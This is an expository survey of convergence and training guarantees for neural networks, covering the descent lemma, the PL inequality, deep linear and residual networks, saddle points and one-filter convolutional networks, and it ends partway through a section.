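# Provable training guarantees for neural networks: from simple architectures to deep residual networks

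## What a training guarantee claims, and what a residual network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. The standard search method, gradient descent, works reliably on networks with more than a hundred layers, but mathematicians can explain this only in part. A training guarantee is a theorem that a particular gradient method, applied to a particular network and data, reaches a given loss within a given number of steps. A learning guarantee also bounds the error on new examples. Both kinds of theorem exist for many simplified networks. Since 2018 there has also been a training guarantee for deep convolutional residual networks, which are widely used in image recognition, but it covers only networks far wider than any in use.

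### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A feedforward network of depth L computes its output in L layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width m is the number of units in a layer. Given n training examples, each an input of dimension d paired with a correct answer, the loss F(w) measures the average mismatch between outputs and answers as a function of all the weights w. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the update

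w ← w − η∇F(w),

where ∇F(w) is the vector of partial derivatives and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates ∇F(w) from a small random batch of examples, because a pass over the full dataset for every update would cost too much.

Two weights are enough to show why this is hard to analyse. Take the network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it on one example with input 1 and answer 1. The loss is

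F(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

A convex function's value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The loss here is not convex, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, but the loss falls in the direction w₁ = w₂ and rises in the direction w₁ = −w₂, so the origin is a saddle point. Gradient descent from a random start almost never ends there, but it does converge there if it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂ and takes small steps. With a third weight, the loss becomes ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and every second derivative at the origin is also zero. This makes the saddle degenerate, and gradient descent moves very slowly near it.

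The loss is not convex even close to the solutions. The zero-loss weights form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, and the midpoint of two solutions on the same branch lies off the curve, where the loss is positive. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that a model with more weights than equations to satisfy typically has a curved surface of solutions and a loss that is non-convex in every neighbourhood of them.

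### Good weights can exist without training reaching them

Three claims are easily confused: that good weights exist, that gradient descent reaches them, and that the trained network is accurate on new data. Experiments by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, distinguish them.

He and colleagues trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network can copy the shallower one exactly by reusing its layers and setting the extra ones to the identity function, so weights at least as good exist. Yet the 34-layer network had higher training error throughout training, and its validation error was 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. Nobody could have predicted this from a proof that good weights exist. Low training error does not guarantee accuracy on new data either. On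 CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they trained a 1202-layer residual network to below 0.1% training error. Its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of their best 110-layer network, which had a similar training error.

Theorems about what a network can represent are therefore a different subject. Most of the theorems below are training guarantees, and a few are learning guarantees. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove a learning guarantee in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They show that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, learns labels generated by a hierarchy of rewriting rules, and they bound the number of examples it needs.

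### The descent lemma and the PL inequality

Nearly every proof starts from the question of when a gradient step lowers the loss. The answer depends on sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose sharpness is at most β everywhere along the step. Taylor's theorem then gives, for any change v in the weights,

F(w + v) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·v + (β/2)‖v‖².

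Substituting the gradient step v = −η∇F(w) gives the descent lemma:

F(w − η∇F(w)) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇F(w)‖².

The factor in front of the squared gradient norm is positive when η < 2/β, so any such step size lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/β, where each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F‖²/(2β). If the loss is non-negative, it can fall by at most F(w₀) in total, where w₀ is the starting point, so the smallest squared gradient norm over T such steps is at most 2βF(w₀)/T.

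That is already a theorem, but a weak one. A small gradient might mean a minimum or a saddle.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality rules out the saddle. With F⋆ for the lowest value of the loss, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F⋆).

Wherever the loss is above its minimum, the slope must be steep in proportion, so every point of zero gradient is a global minimum. Combined with the descent lemma at η = 1/β, the inequality gives

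F(wₖ) − F⋆ ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵏ (F(w₀) − F⋆).

The excess loss shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Boris Polyak published this argument in 1963, and *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) brought it into machine learning. The paper gives x² + 3sin²(x) as an example of a non-convex function that satisfies the inequality, with μ = 1/32. The function's second derivative never exceeds 8, so the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/256, and halving the excess loss takes at most about 180 steps.

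Karimi and colleagues also analyze SGD. With a constant step size η, the expected excess loss falls exponentially, but only down to a floor proportional to η, because the noise in the gradient estimates persists. A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows the descent, which helps explain, at least heuristically, why people often cut the step size late in training.

Neither tool applies directly to a neural network. The PL inequality fails at any saddle, including the one in the two-weight example. In their retrospective *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list this among the criticisms of their work. Other criticisms they list are that the inequality is hard to verify, because the sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it, and that μ can be so small that the exponential rate is useless for any realistic number of steps.

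The usual fix is to prove the inequality only in the region the weights pass through during training. In the two-weight example, ½‖∇F‖² equals (w₁² + w₂²)F exactly, so the inequality holds with a good constant well away from the origin. For the squared loss in general, Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel can be used as μ. The tangent kernel is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on pairs of training examples. If that eigenvalue stays above a positive constant throughout a large enough ball around the starting weights, the ball contains a global minimum and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast.

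The descent lemma has a similar problem, because sharpness has no upper bound over all weights. At the solution (1, 1) of the two-weight example, sharpness is 2, which allows any step size below 1. At the equally good solution (100, 0.01), it is about 10,000, and the limit drops to 0.0002. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, deal with this by shrinking the step as the weights grow. They bound the change in the gradient by a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the size of the weights, and set the step size η from the current weights and loss. The resulting bound on the smallest squared gradient after T steps shrinks slowly, at a rate of 1/T^(1/L). Cutting it tenfold takes 10^L times as many steps, which is impractical for 20 layers. If the weights stay bounded, the rate improves to 1/T.

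### The parts of a theorem

Any training guarantee specifies an architecture, an initialisation, a width, an algorithm and some assumptions about the data, and then draws a conclusion. A guarantee that improves on others in one of these respects is usually more limited in another. Besides Mu and Klabjan's theorem, two theorems from 2026 show this trade-off. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers networks built from residual blocks, including convolutional and normalised ones, with all layers trained together. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) covers plain feedforward networks and adds random noise to their training to keep the tangent kernel well behaved even when the weights move far from their starting values.

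| | Mu and Klabjan | Wang | Tsipory and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Plain feedforward, smooth activations | Residual blocks, smooth activations | Plain feedforward, fixed depth, smooth activations |
| Initialisation | Any | Almost any | Gaussian |
| Width | Any | One block wider than n × output dimension suffices | At least of order n², up to logarithms |
| Algorithm | Gradient descent, steps shrink as weights grow | Gradient descent, small constant step | Continuous-time gradient flow with noise and weight decay |
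| Data | Any | Inputs from a continuous distribution, any labels | Normalised, separable inputs and bounded labels |
| Conclusion | Gradient tends to zero | Gradient falls below a chosen tolerance | Expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor above zero |

Wang's theorem comes closest to a practical architecture. Wang proves a PL-type inequality at every step, but its constant depends on the current weights and may shrink during training. A small gradient implies a small loss only if that constant has not become small too. In the worst case, a tighter tolerance also means the proof has to cover a larger region of weights, which requires a smaller step size.

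None of the three bounds the error on new data.

### The residual network in practice

Theorists would like their guarantees to cover the residual network from the 2015 experiments. It is built from residual blocks, each of which computes x + f(x). A skip connection carries the input x forward, and f adds a correction to it. If the function a block should compute is close to the identity, the weights in f only need to be small.

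In the basic block, f consists of two 3×3 convolutions. Each convolution computes every output value from a 3×3 patch of the image, using the same weights at every position, and has one filter for each output channel. Batch normalisation follows each convolution. It subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. There is a ReLU between the two convolutions and another after the addition.

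For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues stacked these blocks in three stages, which use grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions with 16, 32 and 64 filters, respectively. At the start of the second and third stages, the convolution moves two pixels at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. The number of channels doubles there, so the skip connection fills the extra channels with zeros. The network then averages the last stage's output over all positions and passes the result to a fully connected layer with ten outputs. For ImageNet, they built networks with up to 152 layers and used three-layer blocks in the deeper ones.

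They trained by SGD with momentum 0.9, so each update follows a running sum of past gradients in which older ones shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. A weight decay of 0.0001 pulled the weights towards zero. On CIFAR-10, each batch held 128 images, randomly shifted and flipped. The step size started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and training stopped at 64,000. The 110-layer network first needed about 400 steps with a step size of 0.01. With this training, depth began to help. On ImageNet, the 34-layer residual network had a validation error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer one.

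CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the networks trained on it ranged from 0.27 million weights (20 layers) through 1.7 million (110 layers) to 19.4 million (1202 layers). Fitting ten outputs exactly on every image means satisfying 500,000 equations. The 20-layer network has fewer weights than that, so for the squared loss its tangent kernel is singular at every setting of the weights, and the local PL argument does not apply. The 110-layer network has enough weights in total, but Wang's result requires a single block with more weights than equations, and the largest block in these networks has about 74,000. ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, gives 1.28 billion equations, far more than the number of weights in any network in the 2015 experiments.

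### Why skip connections keep gradients alive

To update an early layer, training must pass the gradient back through all the later ones. By the chain rule, the gradient is multiplied by the derivative matrix, or Jacobian, of each layer in turn. If every layer of a plain network scales the gradient by 0.9, a hundred layers shrink it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 per layer makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

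In a residual network the activations follow xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ), so each block contributes the factor I + Jₗ to the chain-rule product for the gradient, where I is the identity matrix and Jₗ is the Jacobian of fₗ. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* that expanding this product gives one term that contains no weights. That term carries the gradient at the output directly to every earlier block, and the other terms add corrections.

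They tested this by altering the skip connections. Their original 110-layer network had a test error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. Halving the signal on every skip connection multiplies the direct term by ½ at each of the 54 blocks, and the network then failed to get below 20% error. Halving the branches as well brought the error down to 12.35%. Replacing the skips with learned 1×1 convolutions gave 12.22%. The training error rose too, even though such convolutions can represent the identity, so training had again failed to find good weights that existed.

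The direct path stops gradients from vanishing easily, but it does not stop them from exploding. If each Jₗ has norm up to K, the product can be as large as (1 + K)^L. Scaling the branches by 1/L solves this. The update becomes xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)/L, each factor has norm at most 1 + K/L, and since 1 + z ≤ e^z for every z, the Jacobian of the whole network satisfies

‖J‖ ≤ (1 + K/L)^L ≤ e^K.

Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, gives this bound and a lower bound. When L > K, no direction shrinks to less than (1 − K/L)^L times its original length, and this factor tends to e^(−K) as L grows. With K = 2 and 100 blocks, the network multiplies the size of any small change in its input by a factor between 0.13 and 7.3, and adding more blocks barely changes these limits.

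Practical networks contain no explicit factor of 1/L. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found that batch normalisation shrinks the branches relative to the skips by a factor of about √L at initialisation. This is weaker than scaling by 1/L, so the worst-case bound grows with depth as e^(K√L).

Even with the 1/L scaling, the bound does not prove that training succeeds, because it concerns derivatives with respect to activations, while training changes the weights. If all the weights inside every branch are zero, each block is exactly the identity and gradients pass through it unchanged. Yet the gradient with respect to each convolution in the branches is zero, whatever the data, so those weights never change. The bound also assumes that K stays fixed, but it does not prevent the weights from growing during training.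 In practice, He and colleagues found gradients of normal size in their plain networks, which also used batch normalisation, but the deeper network still trained worse. Peyré describes a simple residual model in which every local minimum is global, but the saddles become extremely flat as depth grows.

### What to ask of each theorem

The practical recipe supplies the yardstick for the theorems in the following sections. Six of its features cause most of the trouble:

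- Joint training: every step updates all the layers, whereas some proofs train one layer, freeze it and move on.
- Realistic width: the CIFAR-10 networks have 16 to 64 filters per layer for 50,000 images, and many theorems need a width that grows with a power of n.
- Features that change: hidden layers learn new representations during training, while in the most general proofs for very wide networks they hardly move.
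- Ordinary step sizes: training starts at 0.1 with momentum, and in practice it often runs beyond the 2/sharpness limit on which the descent lemma depends.
- Normalisation: batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and most proofs leave it out.
- Accuracy on new data: this takes a learning guarantee, and with it some assumption about where the labels come from.

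## Deep linear residual networks

Without its ReLUs, a network of depth L computes

x ↦ W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ x,

where W₁, …, W_L are the weight matrices. This is a linear function however many layers there are, and linear regression would find the best one directly. Theorists study such networks because training them is still hard in familiar ways. As Zou, Long and Gu (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, the loss is non-convex, errors travel back through every layer, and gradients can vanish or explode.

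Most theorems in this section use the squared loss and whitened inputs, which means inputs rescaled so that their covariance matrix is the identity. Up to a constant, the loss is then

F(W₁, …, W_L) = ½‖W_L ⋯ W₁ − Φ‖²,

where Φ is the matrix that linear regression would find and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. F is convex in the product of the matrices but not in the matrices themselves. The two-weight example of the previous section is the case of 1×1 matrices with L = 2 and Φ = 1.

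### Every local minimum is global

In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that every local minimum is global for linear networks with one hidden layer. They conjectured the same for deeper networks, and Kawaguchi (2016) proved it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. Let the columns of X and Y be the training inputs and targets. The theorem assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. These conditions are mild and do not require whitened inputs. Under them, every local minimum is global and every other critical point (a point of zero gradient) is a saddle, for any depth and any widths.

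With one hidden layer, the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle, but with two or more, some saddles are degenerate and have no such direction, like the origin in the three-weight example. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), gradient descent is guaranteed to converge on shallow linear networks because they have no degenerate saddles, but there was no general proof for deep ones. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, that SGD on deep linear networks with a regularised squared loss converges to the set of critical points with probability one. This set includes saddles, so the result does not guarantee that SGD reaches a minimum, and it does not bound the number of steps needed.

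Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each path through the network switches on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are on.

### No saddles near the identity

A linear residual network writes each matrix as W_l = I + A_l. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, showed that the saddles disappear when every A_l is small. Their proof is short. Let E = W_L ⋯ W₁ − Φ be the error. For whitened inputs, the gradient with respect to A_l is

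(I + A_{l+1})ᵀ ⋯ (I + A_L)ᵀ E (I + A₁)ᵀ ⋯ (I + A_{l−1})ᵀ.

If no A_l stretches any vector by a factor of more than τ < 1, then no I + A_l can shrink a vector by more than a factor of 1 − τ. Every factor except E is therefore invertible, and the gradient can vanish only if E does. Adding up the layers gives a PL inequality:

½‖∇F‖² ≥ L(1 − τ)^(2L−2) F.

This is useful only if the region contains a solution. Hardt and Ma proved that it does when Φ has a positive determinant and L is large enough. Some global minimum then has every A_l of norm at most (4π + 3γ)/L, where γ = max(|log σ_max(Φ)|, |log σ_min(Φ)|). The constants are loose, as Hardt and Ma did not try to optimise them. For a rotation, γ = 0, and with 100 layers the bound gives a PL constant of about 3×10⁻¹⁰. But even a half-turn needs a rotation of only π/100 per layer, so each A_l can have norm about π/100, which gives a PL constant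 of about 0.18. If the determinant is negative, it can be made positive by adding one extra input and an extra output equal to its negative.

The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent stays in the region. Taking a practical cue from it, Hardt and Ma trained a convolutional residual network without batch normalisation, starting the convolutions near zero. The network reached a test error of 6.38% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best 110-layer network of He and colleagues.

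### Starting exactly at the identity

In *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018) proved that gradient descent with whitened inputs and every layer initialized to the identity matrix succeeds in two cases.

In the first case, the initial loss is below a fixed constant and the network is deep enough. The number of steps to reach loss ε is then polynomial in L, d and the size of Φ, and proportional to log(1/ε). The proof uses induction to show both that the loss falls exponentially and that the layers stay within a distance of order 1/L from the identity. The exponential decrease in loss limits how far the layers move, and while they stay this close to the identity, the PL inequality ensures that the loss keeps falling.

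In the second case, Φ is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, and the initial loss can be large. All the layers then remain equal to each other and keep the eigenvectors of Φ, so the problem splits into one scalar problem per eigenvalue. If s is an eigenvalue of the layers and λ the matching eigenvalue of Φ, each step is

s ← s − η s^(L−1)(s^L − λ).

Starting from 1, s moves towards the L-th root of λ without overshooting if η is at most 1/(L(1 + ‖Φ‖²)) and L exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of ‖Φ‖ to the smallest eigenvalue. The number of steps is again polynomial in L, and also in that ratio.

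By the same formula, the method fails when λ is negative and L is even, because s^L cannot be negative and the loss never falls below λ²/2. Adding a penalty on the layers' distance from the identity does not help. The diagonal matrix Φ with entries −1, −1, 1, …, 1 is a half-turn in one plane and has a positive determinant, so by Hardt and Ma's theorem a deep network can represent it with layers close to the identity, but gradient descent from the identity never reaches those layers.

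A matrix Φ can satisfy uᵀΦu > 0 for every nonzero u without being symmetric, as a rotation by less than 90° does. For this wider class, Bartlett and colleagues prove a polynomial running time only for a modified algorithm. After every step, the algorithm projects the product of the layers onto a set of such matrices and then factors the result evenly among the layers, which nobody does in practice.

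### Exponential time in one dimension

The failure depends on an exact symmetry between the layers, but breaking that symmetry with random initialization is not enough to make training fast when the layers are 1×1. The loss is then a function of the product w₁w₂⋯w_L, for example ½(w₁⋯w_L + 1)², and *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) shows that gradient descent from standard random starting points takes a number of steps exponential in L.

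One such start is Xavier initialisation, which draws weights with mean zero and variance 1/width, which is 1 here. The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is then below 0.8, so the expected absolute value of a product of 100 such weights is below 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁻¹⁰. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is tiny at initialisation. The lower bound holds except with exponentially small probability, even for step sizes that grow exponentially with depth.

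Weights that start near 1 run into the same problem later. The target is negative and the product is positive, so all the weights shrink together. Once they have fallen to ¾, a product of 50 of them is about 6×10⁻⁷, and training is very slow until one weight crosses zero. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound, so gradient descent does converge, in time exponential in L up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

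In higher dimensions, exponential growth of training time with depth seems avoidable. Shamir trained networks of 25×25 matrices to fit −I, with depths from 2 to 8 and up to a billion steps per run. The time appeared to grow exponentially with depth for Xavier initialisation and for the identity plus very small noise (variance 1/(dL)² per entry), but not for the identity plus larger noise (variance 1/(dL)). Shamir's explanation is that a scalar product must pass through zero to change sign, whereas a path between matrices can go around zero.

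### Initialisations that avoid the saddle

Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, removed the exponential by changing how one layer is initialized. They initialized the last matrix to zero and all the others to the identity. Each layer need only be at least as wide as the input, and Φ can be any matrix.

Their proof uses a conserved quantity. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, the matrices

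D_l = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ

never change. With two scalar layers, this means that w₂² − w₁² is constant. Starting from (1, 0), it equals −1 throughout, so |w₁| never drops below 1 and the path cannot approach the saddle at the origin. Compare the near-identity start (0.999, 1.001), which Wu and colleagues ran with target −1. There the constant is 0.004, and the path has to cross w₁ = 0 at w₂ ≈ 0.06, right beside the saddle.

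For deeper networks, the conserved matrices give

(W_{L−1}⋯W₁)(W_{L−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^(L−1),

whose eigenvalues are all at least 1. The gradient for the last layer alone is then large enough to satisfy ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2F, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2t), whatever the depth.

With discrete gradient steps, the quantity is only approximately conserved. *Mean field conservation laws* (Peyré, 2026) makes the same caveat. It describes, for two-layer linear networks, a version of this law whose size does not grow with the width, and its use in a new convergence proof. Wu and colleagues control the drift with a step size of order 1/L³, which leads to a bound of O(L³ log(1/ε)) steps. This bound is polynomial, but its constants are large. For 100 scalar layers and target −1, the theorem requires a step size of at most about 4×10⁻⁹ and guarantees only that the loss halves within about 350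 million steps. Training was much faster in their experiments, where the number of steps grew roughly as √L for the target −I and as L for random targets.

They also tried the idea on nonlinear residual networks, initialising the last matrix of every branch and the output layer to zero. This trained a 10,000-layer network on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, whereas training with Xavier initialisation diverged at 2,000 layers.

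Zou and colleagues put the extra freedom in the width instead. Their network computes

x ↦ B(I + A_L)⋯(I + A₁)A x,

where A and B are fixed random Gaussian matrices and training changes only the hidden layers, which start at A_l = 0. The inputs need not be whitened. With k outputs, a data matrix of rank r, and κ for the condition number of the data's covariance, gradient descent reaches the best linear loss to within ε in O(κ log(1/ε)) steps if the width is at least of order krκ², up to logarithms, and at least of order d + k. Depth does not appear in either bound. The earlier width condition for plain linear networks, by Simon Du and Wei Hu, was of order Lkrκ³ + d. In a wide network, small changes to the hidden layers have a large effect on the output, so training can fit the data while those layers stay close to the identity, where the gradient is reliably steep.

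CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images with 3,072 input values, so for full-rank data kr is about 30,000, even before multiplying by κ². With a less random choice of A and B, a width of d + k is enough, or 3,082 for CIFAR-10. A copies the input into d hidden units, and B takes the output from k other units and scales it by a large enough multiplier. The network's initial output is zero, as in Wu and colleagues' scheme. If B instead takes the output from the same units that A copies the input into, the guarantee no longer holds, and gradient descent got stuck in an experiment with targets close to −x.

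Zou and colleagues also cover SGD, but the required width grows by a factor of (n/batch size)², which is about 150,000 for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The number of steps also grows in proportion to 1/ε unless some linear function fits the data exactly. A and B never change, so this is not quite joint training.

### Eight minima around one flat saddle

The half-turn that defeats identity initialisation also shows clearly what depth does to a saddle. Matrices that rotate and scale the plane multiply like complex numbers, so a network built from them has a loss over complex variables. Peyré presents an example of this kind, which he credits to Raphaël Barboni. Let eight layers share one complex weight z, each multiplying its input by 1 + z/8, and let the target be the half-turn, −1:

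F(z) = ½|(1 + z/8)⁸ + 1|².

The loss is zero when 1 + z/8 is one of the eight complex numbers whose eighth power is −1. This gives eight global minima, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 8 around z = −8. The two closest to the identity (z = 0) are at about −0.61 ± 3.06i. The gradient has size

|1 + z/8|⁷ · |(1 + z/8)⁸ + 1|,

so the only other critical point is z = −8, where F = ½. At distance 8r from that point in direction θ, the loss is ½(1 + 2r⁸ cos 8θ + r¹⁶). Close to the point, this is below ½ in eight directions and above it in the eight between them. The point is a saddle, and there are no local minima besides the eight global ones.

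This landscape fully meets the standard of Kawaguchi's theorem, but gradient flow can still be slow to escape the saddle. At z = −7, one unit from the saddle, the derivative (1 + z/8)⁷ is (1/8)⁷, or about 5×10⁻⁷, and the loss differs from ½ by only 6×10⁻⁸. Even though this point is directly downhill from the saddle, gradient flow needs about 350,000 units of time to escape from there, or 3.5 million steps at a step size of 0.1.

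Whether training meets this plateau depends on where it starts. Let p = (1 + z/8)⁸ be the network's output. Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = −|1 + z/8|¹⁴ (p + 1),

so p heads for the target in a straight line, at a speed that drops to zero if p reaches 0. From the identity, p starts at 1 and the line to −1 runs straight through 0. That is the failure Bartlett and colleagues found. From z = 0.01i, the line misses 0 by about 0.005, and training gets through, but there p moves at about 0.0001 per unit of time, compared with 2 at the start. For a quarter-turn, with target i, the line never comes within 0.7 of 0 and there is no plateau to cross.

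More layers make the saddle flatter. Where each layer halves the signal, the derivative is 2^(−(L−1)), which is 0.008 for 8 layers and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. But the saddle is at z = −L, so it moves further from the identity as L grows. At z = −7, a 100-layer network has a derivative of about 8×10⁻⁴, over a thousand times larger than with 8 layers, because (1 + z/L)^L approaches eᶻ as L grows (a simple case of the differential-equation view of depth). Depth does the most harm when the weights are far from the identity, or when training starts from a point where it has to shrink the signal almost to nothing before it can recover.

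### Nonlinear residual networks and linear predictors

Nonlinear networks can have local minima that are not global, so Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, asked for less: can a local minimum be worse than the best linear predictor? For a network of the form

x ↦ wᵀ(x + V f(x)),

the answer is no. Here f can be a nonlinear network of any depth, w and V are trainable, and there is a single output. The theorem needs no assumption about the data, and little about the loss beyond smoothness and convexity in the output.

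The reason is that changing w and V can move the network's output towards that of any linear predictor w⋆ᵀx. When w is not zero, changing w in the direction w⋆ − w and V in the direction −w w⋆ᵀV/‖w‖² moves the output on every example straight towards the linear prediction. The loss is convex in the output, so it initially falls along this path if the linear predictor has a lower loss. When w is zero and the linear predictor has a lower loss, Shamir shows that either the gradient is nonzero or the loss curves downwards in some direction.

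This result covers one residual block with a skip connection that leads directly to the output layer. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, extended the comparison with linear predictors to chains of several blocks, under geometric conditions on the critical point. They also found data on which a fully connected network's local minima are no better than linear regression, while a residual network can do strictly better. Another of their examples shows that the representation may not become more useful after each block, even at a global minimum, which is a reason for caution about proofs that go block by block. Kawaguchi and Bengio (2019) used a different baseline, proving that for one type of deep residual network, no local minimum is worse than the best model on any fixed set of features.

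None of this guarantees that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. Shamir's lower bound on the gradient is the excess loss over the linear predictor divided by

√(2‖w‖² + ‖w⋆‖²(2 + ‖V‖²/‖w‖²)).

If w and w⋆ have norm 1 and V has norm 1,000, the gradient may be only a thousandth of the excess loss, and if V keeps growing, the bound approaches zero. Shamir had to change the architecture slightly to prove that SGD matches the best linear predictor. Keeping the weights bounded would not guarantee a short running time either. The one-dimensional linear networks that take exponentially long to train satisfy every assumption of Kawaguchi's theorem.

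## Networks with one hidden layer or one convolutional filter

Once ReLUs are restored, the success of gradient descent depends on the data as well as on the network. Most theorems in this section simplify the problem by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels come from a planted target, a network whose unknown weights gradient descent has to recover. Many of them analyse the population loss, the average loss over all possible inputs, as if the training set were infinite. A low population loss means accurate predictions on new data, but a theorem about it does not show how many training examples are enough.

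### One filter on separate patches

Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a very small convolutional network. It cuts the input into m patches x₁, …, x_m that do not overlap, applies the same filter w to each, and averages the results:

f(x; w) = (1/m) Σᵢ σ(w·xᵢ),

where σ is the ReLU. The labels come from the same network with an unknown filter w⋆.

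This problem is hard if the inputs can be anything. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that getting the loss below a small threshold is NP-complete, even though a filter with zero loss exists. Their proof encodes a puzzle in which a set must be divided into m parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one part. Each element becomes an input with label 1/m, each listed subset becomes an input with label 0, and any filter that fits the labels closely gives a valid division. They built 800 training examples from a puzzle with 40 elements and 760 subsets. AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight, got stuck at a loss of 0.06 on these examples, compared with about 0.1 for a filter of zeros. On 800 Gaussian inputs with labels from the same filter, AdaGrad recovered the filter.

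Gaussian inputs are easier because the expected product of two ReLU units depends only on the lengths of their weight vectors u and v and on the angle θ between them:

E[σ(u·x)σ(v·x)] = (1/2π)‖u‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

To derive this, project x onto the plane that contains u and v. The projection has a uniformly random direction, and its squared length is independent of the direction and averages 2. Both units are active only on an arc of size π − θ, and integrating the product of two cosines over this arc gives the formula. For unit vectors, the result is ½ when they coincide, about 0.16 at a right angle and 0 when they are opposite. Differentiating with respect to u gives

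(1/2π)(‖v‖ sin θ · u/‖u‖ + (π − θ)v).

Units on different patches have independent inputs, so they count as being at a right angle. Let w⋆ have length 1, and let θ now be the angle between w and w⋆. Expanding the squared loss and differentiating each term gives

∇F(w) = c w − ((π − θ)/(πm)) w⋆,

where the number c depends on θ and ‖w‖ and is never above 1. With a step size below 1, a gradient step therefore multiplies w by a positive number and adds a positive multiple of w⋆. The angle shrinks at every step unless it is exactly π, which has probability zero for a random start.

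Gradient descent could still stall at a local maximum at w = 0 or at a degenerate saddle at −((m − 1)/(m + π − 1))w⋆, which is −0.74w⋆ for m = 10 patches. Brutzkus and Globerson show that, with high probability, its path stays bounded away from both points. The descent lemma then applies with a fixed bound on sharpness, and gradient descent reaches a loss of order ε in about 1/ε² steps.

The proof assumes that the patches do not overlap. In a practical 3×3 convolution that moves one pixel at a time, neighbouring patches share six of their nine positions. Brutzkus and Globerson give an example with a two-entry filter, also moving one position at a time, where w⋆ is proportional to (−1, 1). If the first entry of w starts positive and the second negative, those signs never change, so at least a quarter of random starts fail. In experiments with more than 1,200 target filters of various sizes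 and overlaps, a random start found the target at least one time in 17, so a few dozen restarts would usually be enough.

### Learned output weights and a reversed filter

Averaging fixes the output weights in advance. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, let gradient descent learn them too. Their network computes Σᵢ aᵢσ(w·xᵢ), where w = v/‖v‖ always has length 1, and the target has filter w⋆ and output weights a⋆. If φ is the angle between w and w⋆, the gradient with respect to v is the part of

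−(1/(2π‖v‖)) (a·a⋆)(π − φ) w⋆

that is perpendicular to v. The sign of a·a⋆ therefore decides the outcome. While it is positive, each step turns the filter towards w⋆, and while it is negative, each step turns the filter away.

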